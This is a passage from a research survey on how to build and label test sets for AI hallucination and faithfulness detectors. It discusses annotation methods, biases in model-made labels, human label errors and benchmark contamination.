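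In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared three model judges with human labels on 402 answers, about 13% of which were unfaithful. With the prompts the team selected, the judges detected between 44% and 68% of the unfaithful answers.

The second version of the benchmark replaced the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes an earlier check of the two models on 320 labelled answers, and the reported scores imply that 68 of those answers were unfaithful. Gemini caught 33 of the 68 and wrongly flagged 42 faithful answers, while GPT-5 caught 46 and wrongly flagged 69.

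Gemini missed half of the unfaithful answers, but it raised nearly as many false alarms as it had misses. Its 75 flags therefore give an overall error rate of 23%, close to the true rate of 21%, while GPT-5's flags would give 36%. Gemini's misses and false alarms may not balance when the documents or generators change, and the human checks combine documents of all lengths. The benchmark's documents average only 2,500 tokens, or about 1,600 words. If the labelled answers have similar sources, we can learn little from these results about how well the judges work at 20,000 words.

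### People who already know the text

Human-labelled datasets of long documents are still scarce. In 2025, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein named LongSciVerify and LongEval as two of the few for summaries, in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*. TRIVIA+, *DeepFact* and *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* have since added human labels for other kinds of long material.

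Hiring people who have already read the source reduces the labour. For *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) recruited 14 readers of recent novels and bought the 26 books they listed, which average 121,000 tokens. Models wrote five summaries of each book, GPT-4 split the summaries into 3,158 claims, and the readers judged each claim and quoted evidence from the book where they could.

Checking the five summaries of one book took about 11 hours, or 5.4 minutes per claim. Reading a book of this length at 240 words a minute would add about 6.5 hours, so hiring people who already knew the books cut the work from roughly 17.5 hours per book to 11. Most of the work remained because they still had to find evidence and explain their decisions. The whole project cost $5,200.

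About half of the unfaithful claims that Kim and colleagues analysed required indirect reasoning to refute. For claims about themes, one annotator said that 20 or 30 quotations would have served equally well as evidence. Model judges did worse when given only the passages that the annotators had quoted than when given automatically retrieved passages or the whole book.

The method depends on finding people who know the text, which is easier for popular novels than for contracts or clinical reports. It may also yield few errors. In the seven books the team used to test detectors, only 69 of 723 claims were unfaithful. The best judge in 2024, Claude 3 Opus with the whole book, reached an F1 of 58% on those claims, but 69 errors are too few to compare detectors closely.

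### Paired true and false claims

Readers can produce a balanced test faster by writing the claims themselves. In *One Thousand and One Pairs*, Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024) had readers of 67 novels write 1,001 pairs, each with one true and one false claim about the same point. In one pair from the dataset, NoCha, a character called Nusis examines a "reagents key". The true claim is that she cannot work out what type of portal it opens, and the false claim is that she can. The reader explained that the object is really a cure for poisoning, so there is no portal to identify.

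Readers usually wrote six to ten pairs an hour, and the dataset cost $3,330. To check the labels, other people who had read the same books judged 152 of the claims, and they agreed with 148 of the labels (97%). Single annotators on TRIVIA+ reached only 77%, even though their sources were on average more than 60 times shorter. The comparison favors the novel readers, because they judged claims designed to be clearly true or false, but it shows that a long source does not always lead to unreliable labels.

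A detector gets credit only if it judges both claims in a pair correctly. Guessing scores 25%, and a detector that calls everything true scores 0%. The best model in 2024, GPT-4o, scored 56%, which corresponds to about 75% on single claims if its mistakes were independent. *PRELUDE* (2025) has since reported that models had "largely conquered" the public part of the dataset, which consists of classic novels.

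The pairs also test whether a detector can combine information from across a text, which short datasets mostly leave out. Karpinska and colleagues had annotators examine 121 pairs to see how much of the book each one required. One or two sentences were enough for 12%, a longer passage was enough for 40%, and 48% needed reasoning over the whole book. By contrast, *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) analyzed 24,100 reasoning traces across nine common datasets and found that most cases require extracting direct evidence and few require combining several sentences. A detector can do well on such cases without being able to follow a plot or compare distant sections of a report.

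However, readers invented most of the false claims. About 30% of the pairs contain a claim written by a model, and even those claims are single sentences, not full summaries. High accuracy on the pairs shows that a detector can check a statement against a book, but not that it will notice the mistakes a generator makes in a long summary.

### Evidence in a known place

A person can check a claim about a 100,000-word book in minutes if they know which chapter to read. *CLIPPER* (2025) has 1,000 pairs of true and false claims from 53 books, and half of the pairs each concern a single chapter. *LongNovel* uses a related shortcut for its Chinese books, so nobody had to summarise 100,000 tokens at once. People summarised sections of 2,000 to 6,000 tokens, and the builders joined neighbouring sections and their summaries to make longer cases.

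Building a test case around a known location in the source works well for contradictions. If a chapter gives a date and somebody changes it in the summary, that chapter is enough to show the error. Checking an invented event requires searching the whole book, because any other chapter could support it. Cases built around one location also tend to be easier. *CLIPPER* describes its claims as much easier to verify than the pairs of claims that readers wrote for NoCha. In 2024, GPT-4-Turbo found a sentence hidden in a long text every time but scored 40% on those pairs.

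### Rewriting summaries to test consistency

Some weaknesses in detectors can be found without labels. Mujahid and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite summaries of long documents in seven ways that should keep them faithful, such as paraphrasing or replacing words with synonyms. A good detector should score the original and the rewrite similarly. All six detectors' scores changed to some degree, and the detectors were less reliable on claims that resembled many parts of the source.

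The method doesn't need an annotator to read the source, but steady scores don't prove that a detector is accurate, because a detector that passes everything would also have steady scores. The scores of MiniCheck, a trained classifier, changed very little under most of the rewrites, yet in *LongNovel* a 7-billion-parameter version had a balanced accuracy of 50% at 16,000 tokens, the same as guessing.

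## Can models label the test cases instead of people?

Models can do much of the labelling, but if all the labels come from one model, the test mainly measures how closely each detector agrees with that model. Models are appealing because they cost less, especially when the sources are long. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) estimated that labelling with a model is 100 to 1,000 times cheaper than labelling with people. The labels can also look acceptable in quality. On TRIVIA+, a plain model judge matched the final human labels 75% of the time, close to the 77% for a single trained annotator.

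When a model labels the test cases, its mistakes become part of the answer key. Suppose the model tends to label an output correct when it attaches a correct figure to the wrong year. A detector with the same weakness gets credit for passing those outputs, while a better detector that catches them loses points for false alarms.

### Four kinds of wrong label

Chen and colleagues measured this effect on TRIVIA+ by scoring the same detectors against the human labels and against four faulty sets of labels. The first set came from a model judge. For the second, they imitated poorly trained annotators by choosing some annotators at random and restoring all their outvoted labels. For the third, they imitated weak quality control by restoring randomly chosen outvoted labels from any annotator. For the fourth, they flipped labels at random. The table shows each detector's F1.

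| Detector | Human labels | Model-made labels | Lost votes of chosen annotators | Lost votes at random | Random flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge | 0.694 | – | 0.680 | 0.651 | 0.609 |
| Model judge with three worked examples | 0.692 | 0.929 | 0.682 | 0.636 | 0.613 |
| Model judge with an optimised prompt | 0.670 | 0.912 | 0.664 | 0.622 | 0.607 |
| Consistency check using Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.675 | 0.763 | 0.678 | 0.644 | 0.611 |
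| Trained classifier | 0.663 | 0.708 | 0.664 | 0.612 | 0.620 |

The plain judge has no score in the model-made column, almost certainly because it generated those labels. The judge with three worked examples uses the same prompt plus the examples, so its score of 0.929 largely reflects agreement between two versions of the same judge.

Part of the rise in F1 comes from a higher base rate, because F1 tends to rise with the share of outputs labelled as errors. Going by its reported scores, the judge flags about 47% of outputs, while people found errors in about 35%. But accuracy shows the same bias. Against human labels, the consistency check is slightly more accurate than the judge with examples, at 75.7% to 73.8%. Against model-made labels, its accuracy is 74.7% to the judge's 93.0%, so someone relying on those labels would wrongly conclude that the judge is much more accurate.

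### Shared mistakes and random mistakes

If a detector is right about a case with probability *p*, a flipped label changes its expected score from *p* to 1 − *p*, a loss of 2*p* − 1. The detector loses 0.9 on an easy case, where *p* is 0.95, and nothing on a case where it can only guess, where *p* is 0.5. If it nearly always makes the same mistake as the labeller, so that *p* is 0.05, it gains 0.9.

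Randomly flipped labels fall mostly on easy cases and lower every detector's score. If a share *e* of the labels is flipped, a detector with true accuracy *a* has a measured accuracy of (1 − 2*e*)*a* + *e*. When *e* is 15%, detectors with true accuracies of 95% and 85% have measured accuracies of 81.5% and 74.5%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 7, but the better detector still scores higher.

Now suppose that 15 labels in a set of 100 cases are wrong, all of them on hard cases, and the weaker detector makes exactly those 15 mistakes. Its measured accuracy is 100%. The stronger detector gets all the hard cases right and five easy ones wrong, so its measured accuracy is 80%.

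The results on TRIVIA+ support this argument only for the model-made labels. Annotators' errors also fall on hard cases, yet they did less damage than random flips. Restoring the lost votes of chosen annotators changed F1 scores by at most 1.4 points, while restoring lost votes at random lowered them by 3 to 6 points and random flips lowered them by 4 to 9. Chen and colleagues suspect that detectors err in both directions on the hard cases, so that gains and losses cancel. A comparison therefore suffers most when some detectors share the labeller's mistakes and others don't, and such mistakes are likely on hard cases.

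Chen and colleagues give the noise level as 15% throughout, but the model's labels were 74.9% accurate, so about 25% were wrong. However, the higher noise level can't explain why the related judges' scores went up.

Model-made labels do less harm in training data than in test data. The classifier's F1 on human-labelled test cases was 0.643 after training on model-made labels and 0.663 after training on human labels. A team that can get only a few human labels should probably use them for the test set.

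Using a labelling model from a different company reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues had nine models judge the free-text answers that 39 models gave to 8,707 exam questions. They also posed the questions as multiple choice, to measure each model's real accuracy and how much its mistakes overlapped with each judge's.

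Goel and colleagues found that judge models gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% to 41%). They also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. The judges scored generators, not detectors, but a judge that accepts mistakes like its own would introduce the same bias into a detector's answer key.

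### Checking the labelling model on a small sample

A common compromise is to have people label a small sample, check a model judge against it, and let the judge label the rest. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* (Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2025) did this to test TOHA, a detector that uses the pattern of a model's attention weights to find errors. Three team members independently labelled about 100 outputs per dataset, and the team kept only those on which all three agreed. Depending on which of five prompts was used, GPT-4o's labels matched theirs on 74% to 86% of the kept outputs for CoQA and 83% to 87% for SQuAD, both question-answering datasets.

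Keeping only the unanimous cases makes the judge look more accurate than it is. Pairs of annotators agreed 80.7% of the time on average. With three annotators giving yes-or-no labels, average pairwise agreement is (1 + 2*u*)/3, where *u* is the share of cases on which all three agree, so *u* was about 71%. The check therefore left out about 29% of the sample, presumably the hardest part. If GPT-4o was right on 85% of the unanimous cases and half of the others, its accuracy on the whole sample would be about 75%.

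For CoQA and SQuAD, the final labels may be better than this suggests, because both datasets come with reference answers. Bazarova and colleagues counted outputs that exactly matched the reference as correct and sent GPT-4o only those that clearly differed from it. This removes many borderline cases but also makes the test easier. For XSum, a set of one-sentence news summaries, GPT-4o alone labelled the outputs, and the reported accuracy checks don't cover that dataset.

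TOHA reached an AUROC of 0.96 on Mistral-7B's SQuAD answers. If 15% of the labels had been wrong at random, even a perfect detector would have scored only about 0.85. So either the filtering removed most of the label errors, or TOHA and GPT-4o respond to the same features of an answer.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a study of coding agents, still used a model to label most of its items. Experts scored 15 of the 54, and the model, calibrated on their scores, labelled the other 39. The paper lists this as a real weakness, since most of its agreement figures measure agreement with the model.

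A sounder check would use a random sample that includes contested cases, and would report the judge's recall *R* and false-alarm rate *A* separately. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes using these rates in the final estimate. In the simplest version, if the judge flags a share *q* of outputs, the true base rate is (*q* − *A*)/(*R* − *A*). For example, if a judge with 80% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate flags 24% of outputs, the formula gives a base rate of 20%.

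That is enough to correct a generator's error rate. Correcting a detector's score also requires knowing how often the detector and the judge are wrong on the same cases, and measuring that requires human labels.

### FaithJudge: reusing human labels from the same source

FaithJudge, a method from Tamber and colleagues, reuses existing human labels to judge new outputs. It starts from a source for which people have already annotated several outputs, such as a FaithBench article with its ten summaries. When a new model summarises that article, the judge's prompt includes the earlier summaries with the suspicious phrases marked, their labels, and references to the relevant parts of the article. The judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, then decides whether the new summary contains an error.

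The examples probably help because generators often make errors on the same passage. If annotators have already marked "tying the record" as an error in one summary of the golf article, the judge is more likely to detect the error when another summary makes the same claim. The examples also show how strictly the annotators applied their rule.

To measure agreement with people, the team had FaithJudge label each FaithBench summary using the other nine as examples. On the 599 summaries with a clear label, its balanced accuracy was 84.0%, compared with 68.8% for the best judge without examples. It caught 322 of the 396 summaries with unwanted errors and wrongly flagged 27 of the 203 consistent ones. When the benign and questionable cases also counted as errors, balanced accuracy fell to 77.6%. On three tasks from RAGTruth, the examples added 4 to 10 points.

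FaithJudge also ranked the ten generators better than Vectara's older leaderboard, which relied on HHEM. It ordered six of the 45 possible pairs of generators differently from the human labels, compared with 16 for the older leaderboard.

The main limit is that FaithJudge needs annotated outputs from the same source. For a new 20,000-word report, people would still have to label several outputs first, though only once per report. Recall rose with the number of examples, so a source with only two or three annotated outputs would probably get worse labels. Mistakes in the annotations can also carry over into FaithJudge's labels, and Tamber and colleagues noticed some in FaithBench. A newer generator may also make an error that appears in none of the examples, and a test on summaries by the same ten generators gives little evidence of whether FaithJudge would catch it.

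The mix of examples may also matter. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad and Ahmed J. (2026) found that a judge accepted 20 to 30 percentage points more answers when most of its examples were acceptable, while the opposite imbalance caused no matching drop. They tested answers to questions about videos, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But a RAGTruth source can have one flawed answer and five clean ones, the kind of imbalance that made their judge too lenient.

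FaithJudge was built to rank generators, and it is better suited to that than to labelling a test for detectors. A detector based on o3-mini would still have an unfair advantage, and the 74 missed summaries would count against any detector that caught them.

### When the human label is wrong

So far the human labels have served as the ground truth. But if models now check some texts better than a single annotator does, a detector that disagrees with the label may be right.

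Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, compared GPT-4o with annotators trained by the US standards agency NIST. Both decided whether a cited passage gave full, partial or no support to a sentence, and they agreed on 56% of 6,742 judgements. Another person then judged a random sample of the disagreements from scratch, and agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original annotator 31%. Some annotators had overlooked statements in the middle or at the end of passages that were typically only 500 to 1,000 characters long.

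One person's judgement doesn't settle which labels were right. Llama-3.1-405B agreed with GPT-4o much more than this person did, with a kappa of 0.60 against 0.29. The two models evidently share labelling tendencies that people don't have, so their agreement is weak evidence that GPT-4o was correct.

Nahum and colleagues found wrong labels in 6% to 21% of the cases they sampled from four older datasets. Correcting the labels raised GPT-4's AUROC from 0.81 to 0.93 and moved DeBERTa from second place to eighth out of nine. DeBERTa is a classifier that had been trained on the original labels of the same datasets, so it may have learned the annotators' mistakes. Human labels can therefore make a test circular too, when the same people label a detector's training data and the test cases.

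However, the experts rechecked only the cases where the models disagreed with the original label. If the models and the annotators had made the same mistake, the wrong label stayed. Corrections could therefore only bring the labels closer to the models' answers, so some of GPT-4's gain may come from how cases were chosen for rechecking.

### Alternatives to a single annotator

A panel improves on one annotator if its members make different mistakes, but models' mistakes overlap, which limits the gain. With FaithJudge's prompt, Qwen-2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o had balanced accuracies of 73%, 78% and 80% on FaithBench, and their majority vote reached 81%. If their mistakes had been independent, the vote would have reached about 86%. A panel of people and models should make more varied mistakes, provided that each member judges the case before seeing the others' verdicts.

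Models can also pick out the cases that people need to settle. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,749 cases from 14 datasets and had four models judge each one. Whenever a model disagreed with the label, three further prompts checked its reasoning for gaps and faulty steps. Two team members reviewed the 344 cases that remained and found 117 wrong labels, 159 ambiguous cases and 68 mistakes by the models.

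The review took roughly 46 hours of labour, at about four minutes per case. Reviewing every case at that pace would have taken 233 hours. After the corrections, the classifier MiniCheck fell from second to fifth of nine detectors. Seo and colleagues excluded from this ranking the four models that had selected the cases, a precaution worth copying. They did not review the other 1,405 cases, so any errors shared by the models and the original annotators would remain there.

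Reviewers should reach their own verdict before they see the model's. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment with 410 annotators on subjective tasks. Model suggestions did not make them faster, but did shift their labels towards the model's. Scored against those labels, the model's F1 was up to 0.56 higher for some categories. Thakur and colleagues found that agreement with GPT-4o rose from 56% to 72% when annotators saw its label first, although the two conditions covered different topics. Showing reviewers the relevant evidence without a verdict should save them some searching and influence their labels less.

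Some tasks have answers that a program can check, such as a calculation with a known result or code that must pass a set of tests. Goel and colleagues used multiple-choice questions of this kind, so they could compare the judges' scores with real accuracy. An answer key avoids the annotator's oversights and the judge's biases, but it covers only the final answer and can miss an unsupported sentence in the explanation. A summary of a long report has no answer key, so people still have to decide at least the disputed cases.

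## How does contamination distort the test, and what can be done about it?

A dataset is contaminated if its sources, answers or labels are in the training data of the generator or the detector. Contamination usually makes a detector score higher than it would on new material, but it can also lower the score or have no visible effect. Most measurements are of models that solve problems rather than check solutions, and the evidence on model judges is mostly indirect. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much contamination changes detectors' scores on faithfulness datasets such as RAGTruth, FaithBench or TRIVIA+.

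The likely bias depends on which model saw what:

| What happened | Likely effect on the detector's score |
|---|---|
| The generator trained on the source | Either direction, because the number and kind of errors change |
| The detector trained on the source or the correct answer | Too high where its memory agrees with the label, too low where it doesn't |
| The detector trained on the labelled cases or close relatives of them | Usually too high |
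| Developers tuned the detector on a public test set over time | Too high |

### When the generator has seen the source

A generator trained on text about an article's subject may invent less, but it may also add facts that the article doesn't contain. For example, given the news text that calls Taylor Swift's album "1988", such a generator may correct the title to "1989", while one with no training data about the album will copy the error. Familiar sources could therefore lead to fewer false claims and more true but unsupported ones, which may be harder for model judges to catch because their training data often includes the same facts.

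Memorisation also changes the signals that some detectors rely on. A generator that has memorised an answer will give it every time and assign it high probability. Consistency checks and probability-based detectors can easily distinguish such answers from guesses, so they would probably do worse on questions new to the generator.

*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) pretrained separate models on data containing different amounts of test material from MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems. Contaminated models did better on those problems, but the gain vanished when the wording or the numbers changed. A detector tested on such a model's solutions to the original problems would have fewer errors to find than one tested on its solutions to new problems.

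Outside controlled experiments, the effect of contamination can be too small to detect. In *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks*, Rahman, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (2025) had seven models write Python classes (units of code that group data with functions) from real software projects. Half of the 400 classes came from CodeSearchNet, an older collection that developers often use to train models, and half came from projects started after March 2025, later than the models' training data. For six models, the share of tests that the code passed did not differ significantly between old and new classes, and for the seventh the difference was negligible.

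The mix of errors did differ. Assertion errors, where the code runs but a check on the result fails, made up 5% of the failures on old classes and 18% on new ones. A detector that catches 40% of assertion errors and 80% of all others would have a recall of 78% on the old classes and 73% on the new ones, although the generators passed about the same share of tests on both.

Contamination is only one possible cause of that shift. Rahman and colleagues assumed that the models had trained on CodeSearchNet, but even if they had, they would have seen separate functions, not whole classes. The new classes also averaged 188 lines, compared with 74 for the old ones. This gap in length was not statistically significant, but it could still affect the errors. The team suggests that newer projects may use more explicit assertions in their tests, but one tool generated the tests for both groups, so the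 difference more likely comes from the code itself.

*QEDBENCH* (2026) reports a similar result for university-level proofs. A search found online solutions for 88 problems and none for another 126. The pass rate of five models was 1.1 percentage points higher on the problems with published solutions, not a significant difference. This may be because a long proof is harder to reproduce from memory than a numerical answer.

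### When the detector has seen the source or the answer

A detector that remembers the correct answer can judge a solution without checking it. One problem in MATH-500, a public set of 500 competition problems, asks how many whole numbers *n* greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect *n*th power. The answer is 7, because *n* must divide 24 and 24 has seven divisors apart from 1. Now consider two flawed solutions:

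- 24 has eight divisors, so the answer is 8.
- The divisors are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 and 12, so the answer is 7.

A detector that has memorized the answer will flag the first solution without detecting that the writer forgot to exclude 1. It will pass the second solution, which wrongly includes 1 and leaves out 24, because the two mistakes cancel out and the final answer is correct.

Contamination raises the score more when fewer flawed solutions end in the right answer. Suppose a test has 100 sound solutions and 100 flawed ones, and 80 of the flawed ones end in a wrong answer. A detector that has memorized the correct answers and checks only the final answer gets 180 of the 200 right, for a balanced accuracy of 90%, but it could only guess on new problems.

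Some models have memorised this material. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the beginning of a problem and asked them to continue. Given the first 40% of the problem above, Qwen2.5-7B wrote out the rest and answered 7. Given the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of them word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also completed 6 of 30 problems from a 2024 maths contest, but none from the same contest in 2025 and none from the newer LiveMathBench.

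A dataset's age alone doesn't prove that a model has memorised it. The same Qwen model completed only one of 272 problems in MinervaMath, which dates from 2022. The completion test measures only verbatim memory, so a model that fails it may still have learned the answers in training.

Contamination is an obvious risk for ProcessBench, a test of step-by-step error detection. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes its 3,400 cases, which come mostly from competition and olympiad problems. Detectors must find the earliest wrong step or confirm that there is none. A detector that has memorized a problem's answer still has to locate the wrong step, but the answer helps it decide whether to look for one. There seems to be no published estimate of how much memorized answers raise ProcessBench scores.

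Requiring detectors to correct the errors they find only partly remedies contamination. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes models that marked the right step in ProcessBench without understanding the mistake. One model found the faulty step in a problem about handshakes, but its correction gave 22 instead of 12. The paper therefore also required a correction that leads to a valid solution. This rules out some lucky guesses, but a detector that has memorized the final answer also has an advantage in writing the correction.

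*Do Before You Judge* (2025) gives indirect evidence that knowing the answer affects how well a judge detects errors. When judges first answered each question themselves and used their answer as a reference, they became much better at spotting wrong answers to questions they had got right, but their judgements became worse on questions they had got wrong. A judge that has memorised an old test would have the advantage of knowing the right answer in nearly every case, and would lose much of that advantage on new questions.

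A model's memory can also lower its score. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had 13 model judges decide whether an answer matched a supplied reference answer. They then replaced the reference with a wrong one and labelled each answer right or wrong according to the new reference. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. The judges' most common error was rejecting answers that matched the new reference.

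When the replacement matched the judge's own answer, accuracy barely changed, so the judges could follow the instructions. The effect is much smaller in some later models. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. A version of Qwen-3-30B that reasons before answering fell from 99.0% to 85.2%, while the standard version fell to 49.3%.

This experiment can't tell apart a judge that memorised the dataset and one that learned the science elsewhere. Both can make the same errors in a faithfulness test, because a judge that relies on its own knowledge will pass true claims that the source doesn't support and may flag false claims that the source does contain.

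Contamination is hard to rule out when a model's training data aren't public. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026), a test of a model that classifies and scores text, researchers could only look for indirect signs of it. Comparing several judges doesn't solve this. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) points out that models may agree because they all trained on the same benchmark.

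### When the detector has trained on the labels

The simplest response to this kind of contamination is to leave out the affected results. *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (Tang, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) combined nine labelled datasets into AggreFact, a benchmark for summary checking. One detector, DAE, had been trained on the labels of one of those datasets, XSumFaith, so the paper omitted DAE's results on older generators' summaries of XSum news articles.

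The comparison still included DAE's result on XSum summaries by newer generators, where it scored 73.1%, six points ahead of the next detector. On summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, DAE came last of the five detectors not based on ChatGPT. Training on examples related to the XSum cases could explain this contrast, but the evidence is weak because DAE ranked third of the five when Tang and colleagues used a single threshold for each detector.

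Training and testing on separate parts of one dataset is normal practice, but it can produce scores that don't hold on other data. Chundru and Biswas (2026), in *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier on HaluEval, for which ChatGPT had written the wrong answers. The classifier's AUROC was 0.977 on HaluEval cases not used in training, but 0.515, barely above chance, on SciFact, a set of biomedical claims. The subject and style also changed, so the drop doesn't measure only the effect of training on data related to the test set. Builders who split a dataset should at least keep all outputs from one source on the same side of the split, or the classifier may learn facts about a source that help it in the test.

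Overlap doesn't always raise the score. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained reward models, which score answers so that another model can learn to write better ones. *RewardBench* (2024), a common benchmark for reward models, tests whether they can pick the better of two answers, a task close to error detection. After publishing their models, the team learned that 5,402 prompts in the training data overlapped with RewardBench. They removed most of the overlap and retrained two models, whose scores rose by 0.5 and 0.6 points.

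The overlapping examples shared prompts with RewardBench, but not necessarily the answers or the preferences between them. The team suspects that many of the removed examples trained models toward preferences that differed from RewardBench's. If the labels had been copied too, the effect would probably have been different.

Searching for shared strings of words, as the team did, misses reworded copies. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) showed that such searches fail to catch paraphrased or translated test items, and that a 13-billion-parameter model trained on those items could match GPT-4 on the benchmark. The paper also reported test items in data written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The overlap with RewardBench may have a similar origin, since a language model wrote the prompts and may have been trained on the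 test. Builders can therefore contaminate a detector without downloading the test set.

### When developers tune on a public test

A public test set can give misleading scores even if no model trains on it. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of a detector, each with a true accuracy of 80%, on the same 500 cases. Chance moves each score by about 1.8 points. If the versions' results were independent, the best of the 20 would score about 83% on average, and the team would report an improvement that doesn't exist. With 5,000 cases, the expected gain from luck would be about one point. Versions of one detector make many of the same mistakes, so this gain would be smaller in practice, but hundreds of teams may choose prompts, thresholds and training data by their scores on a popular test.

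A new test can reveal this problem, but only if it is as hard as the old one. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a successor to RewardBench that uses mostly unseen prompts written by people. Leading models scored 20 or more points lower on it than on the original. But on the new test, models must pick the one right answer out of four, so guessing gives 25% instead of 50%.

By a rough calculation, the change in format could explain about 11 of the 18 points that one Skywork model lost between the old test and the new one. The model scored 93.8% on the old test. If it preferred the right answer to each of three wrong ones with that probability, independently, it would choose correctly 0.938³, or 83%, of the time. It actually scored 75.8%. Harder questions, tuning on the old test and memory would together account for the other seven points.

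The version of this model retrained without most of the overlapping prompts scored 75.3% on the new test. If the overlap had inflated the original model's score on the old test, its score should have fallen more than the retrained model's on the new test. It fell slightly less, so these scores are not evidence that the overlap helped.

### New sources expire

The most direct defence is to use sources published after both models' knowledge cutoffs. The later cutoff is often the detector's when the detector is built on a recent model. Some teams apply a similar rule to whole benchmarks. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) used only benchmarks released no more than a month before the model it trained.

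A model's training cutoff can be much earlier than its release date. Rahman and colleagues list a cutoff of October 2024 for GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. This gap leaves time to collect and label new sources, but labeling is slow when the sources are long. Two full-time annotators would need about five weeks to label 1,000 outputs, using the earlier estimate of 23 minutes per output for 20,000-word sources with ten outputs each. If they also had to search each source for missing support, they would need about 13 weeks. The set would then stay uncontaminated only until a model with a later cutoff appeared.

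A new document also contains old facts. An article about this year's Masters may list past champions, and a detector can check that list from memory. Dataset builders could label which claims depend on new information and report scores on them separately.

Some builders choose old sources instead. *SciHallu* (Hossain, Ray Choudhury and Alhoori, 2025) used 66,552 paragraphs from 2,377 research papers published between 2018 and 2021, before language models were in wide use, so that people would almost certainly have written the text. GPT-4o-mini then made changes to the paragraphs, some of which introduced errors and some of which kept the meaning.

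Human authorship matters because the original paragraph is the standard of correctness. If that paragraph already contained a false claim written by a model, a lightly edited copy would be labeled "correct". The disadvantage of using these papers is that current detectors may have been trained on any of them.

This conflict is less serious for ordinary faithfulness tests, where an error in the source doesn't make the label wrong. Builders who need text that is both recent and human could use transcripts of hearings or interviews, though people increasingly prepare spoken remarks with AI too.

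### Private test sets are hard to audit

Keeping part of a test private protects that part from contamination for longer. Google DeepMind published 860 of the examples in FACTS Grounding and kept the other 859 private. But the leaderboard averages the scores on the two parts, so if contamination raised a generator's public score by six points, its overall score would rise by three.

Comparing the two parts can reveal contamination, but only if the effect is fairly large. For a model that scores about 80%, chance alone can produce a difference of nearly four points between two random sets of 860 examples. The comparison is also valid only if the builders divided the examples at random.

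Outsiders can't check private labels, which is a serious drawback. Nahum and colleagues found enough wrong labels in public datasets to change the ranking of detectors. If those datasets had been private, other researchers could not have found the errors.

Secrecy also can't be complete, because testing a commercial detector requires the builders to send the cases to the company that runs it, unless the company provides a copy they can run themselves. A reasonable compromise is to publish a random sample of the private cases each year for inspection and replace them with new ones.

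### Fresh questions still need labels

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) generates new questions for each test instead of using a fixed set. For one task, a program picks 5,000 Wikipedia pages, 500 from each of ten difficulty levels. A language model writes a question about a random section of each page and then answers it from the text. The team checked a sample of these reference answers and found that 2.8% were wrong.

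Fresh questions make it harder to compare results from different dates. Bang and colleagues limit this problem by keeping the mix of difficulty levels constant. Across three runs, a model's scores had an average standard deviation of about one percentage point or less.

The team wants to know whether generators can answer from what they learned in training, so for this task it deliberately uses old pages that were probably in their training data. Generating new questions prevents a model from memorising the test, but a detector could still have been trained on the pages.

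*JudgeAgent* (2025) gives some evidence that testing on newly generated questions reduces the effect of contamination. Training models on a benchmark's questions raised their scores on those questions considerably, but on new follow-up questions much less.

HalluLens tests generators. It is easy to adapt for detectors when the answer is a word or phrase, because comparing the answer with the reference gives the label. But a person has to label each long summary. Even at ReaLMistake's six minutes per case, labeling 1,000 new cases for each edition would take about 100 hours.

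Some fresh tests avoid this cost because the way each case is built determines its label. Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions, whose answers a program can calculate. Another task in HalluLens asks about things that don't exist, such as an animal called "Penapis lusitanica". A generator that describes the animal has made an error by definition, and GPT-4o failed to reject these invented things 42% of the time. However, a detector could do well on this task by flagging every unfamiliar name, which would work poorly on documents about small companies or new products.

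### Altered sources separate reading from memory

If a detector was trained on a source, changing facts in that source can make its memory of the original useless or even harmful. A dataset builder could change the year of a merger from 2019 to 2017 throughout a report, then test the detector on two summaries, one with each date. The 2017 summary is now faithful to the report, so a detector that accepts the 2019 summary is relying on memory or has missed the date.

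Small changes take little work and keep most of the text natural, but the builder has to find and fix everything in the document that conflicts with them. For example, if the builder changes the date of a merger but another paragraph still says that it took place two years before a 2021 election, the report contradicts itself. Someone may have to read the whole document to catch such conflicts, so small changes save much less work when the source is long.

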